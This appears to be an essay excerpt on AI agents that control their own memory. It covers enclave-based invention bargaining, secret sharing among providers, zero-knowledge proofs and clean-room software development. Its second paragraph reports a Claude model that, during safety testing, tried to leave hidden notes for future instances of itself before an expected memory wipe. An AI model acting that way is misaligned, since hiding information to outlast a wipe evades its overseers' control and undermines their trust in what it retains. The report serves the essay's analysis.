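AI agents may be able to choose what they remember. Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an agent might gain a strategic advantage by not storing new data. They call this important and understudied, partly because it is unclear which equilibrium concept suits a player that controls its own memory.

A promise to forget may be hard to trust. During safety testing, a Claude model that expected a memory wipe tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Anyone relying on an agent to forget would need to know that it had left no notes and that its operator had kept no logs or backups.

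An agent that forgets has an advantage over one that refuses to look, because it can use the information first. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a form of hold-up. An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. If the investor refused to look, the inventor would be protected, but there would be no deal.

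One proposed solution is for an inventor and an investor to each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If they don't, it deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing but only 40 to the inventor alone. Without the enclave, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, while the investor gets 0. In the enclave, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30. Stephenson and colleagues show that this arrangement can tolerate fairly large errors by the agents, provided the investor's agent has a spending limit and the inventor's agent can reject low offers.

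An enclave provider might still steal an invention if it were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several providers so that only a group of a certain size can reconstruct it. Suppose each provider who joins a theft has a 50% chance of triggering detection, and detection costs each thief 1 million. A provider who could steal the invention alone would do so if it were worth more than 1 million. If the theft takes three providers, they have a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection, and each gets a third of the proceeds, so they would steal the invention only if it were worth more than 21 million. This assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which they may not be if all the providers use the same flawed chip.

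An inventor could avoid relying on hardware by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing why. The inventor might prove that a machine meets a performance standard without disclosing its design. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which questions to ask. In their example, a buyer receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds using very little fuel, assumes it is a forklift, and finds out after paying that it is an elephant. Even a narrow proof may reveal too much, because just knowing that something is possible can help a competitor.

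Early results with language models are discouraging. Before their disclosure experiment, Bottazzi and Park let models negotiate in the board game Diplomacy under rules that kept their discussions secret unless they reached a formal pact. The researchers expected these rules to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones than in ordinary negotiations. The researchers suspect the models did not recognise when they were protected.

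### Clean-room development

Software companies have long had to prove that their programmers did not look at a competitor's code. Copyright law generally allows a company to write a program that does the same job as a competitor's, but not to copy the code. If the two programs are similar, a programmer who has read the original will find it hard to show a court that the similarities are innocent. A company may therefore stop its programmers from reading code that would be useful to them.

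Clean-room development is the standard way to prove that one has not looked. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used it to produce a version of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in software that starts the computer. One team studied IBM's code and wrote a description, which could cover what the software had to do but not how IBM had written it. A programmer who had not seen the code then wrote a new version from the description.

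Code written in a clean room can also serve as evidence about code written outside one. When Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, NEC had an independent engineer write new microcode without access to Intel's. The new version resembled Intel's in many of the places where NEC's original did, which suggested that the similarities came from the task itself. In 1989, a US court found that NEC had not infringed.

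Despite these safeguards, a programmer in a clean room could secretly read the original at home. The method discourages this by making detection more likely and the consequences of getting caught worse. The company keeps records of everything that passes between the teams and may have to produce them in court, and several people would have to lie under oath to hide a breach. As in the envelope game, honesty can be the better choice even if detection isn't certain.

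Earlier exposure is the hardest thing to rule out. A company can ask programmers about their past work and choose people who have never dealt with the original product. A language model that writes code is harder to vet, because the original may have been in its training data. The company could give the model only the description and keep a complete record of the session, but that record would not cover what the model learned beforehand.
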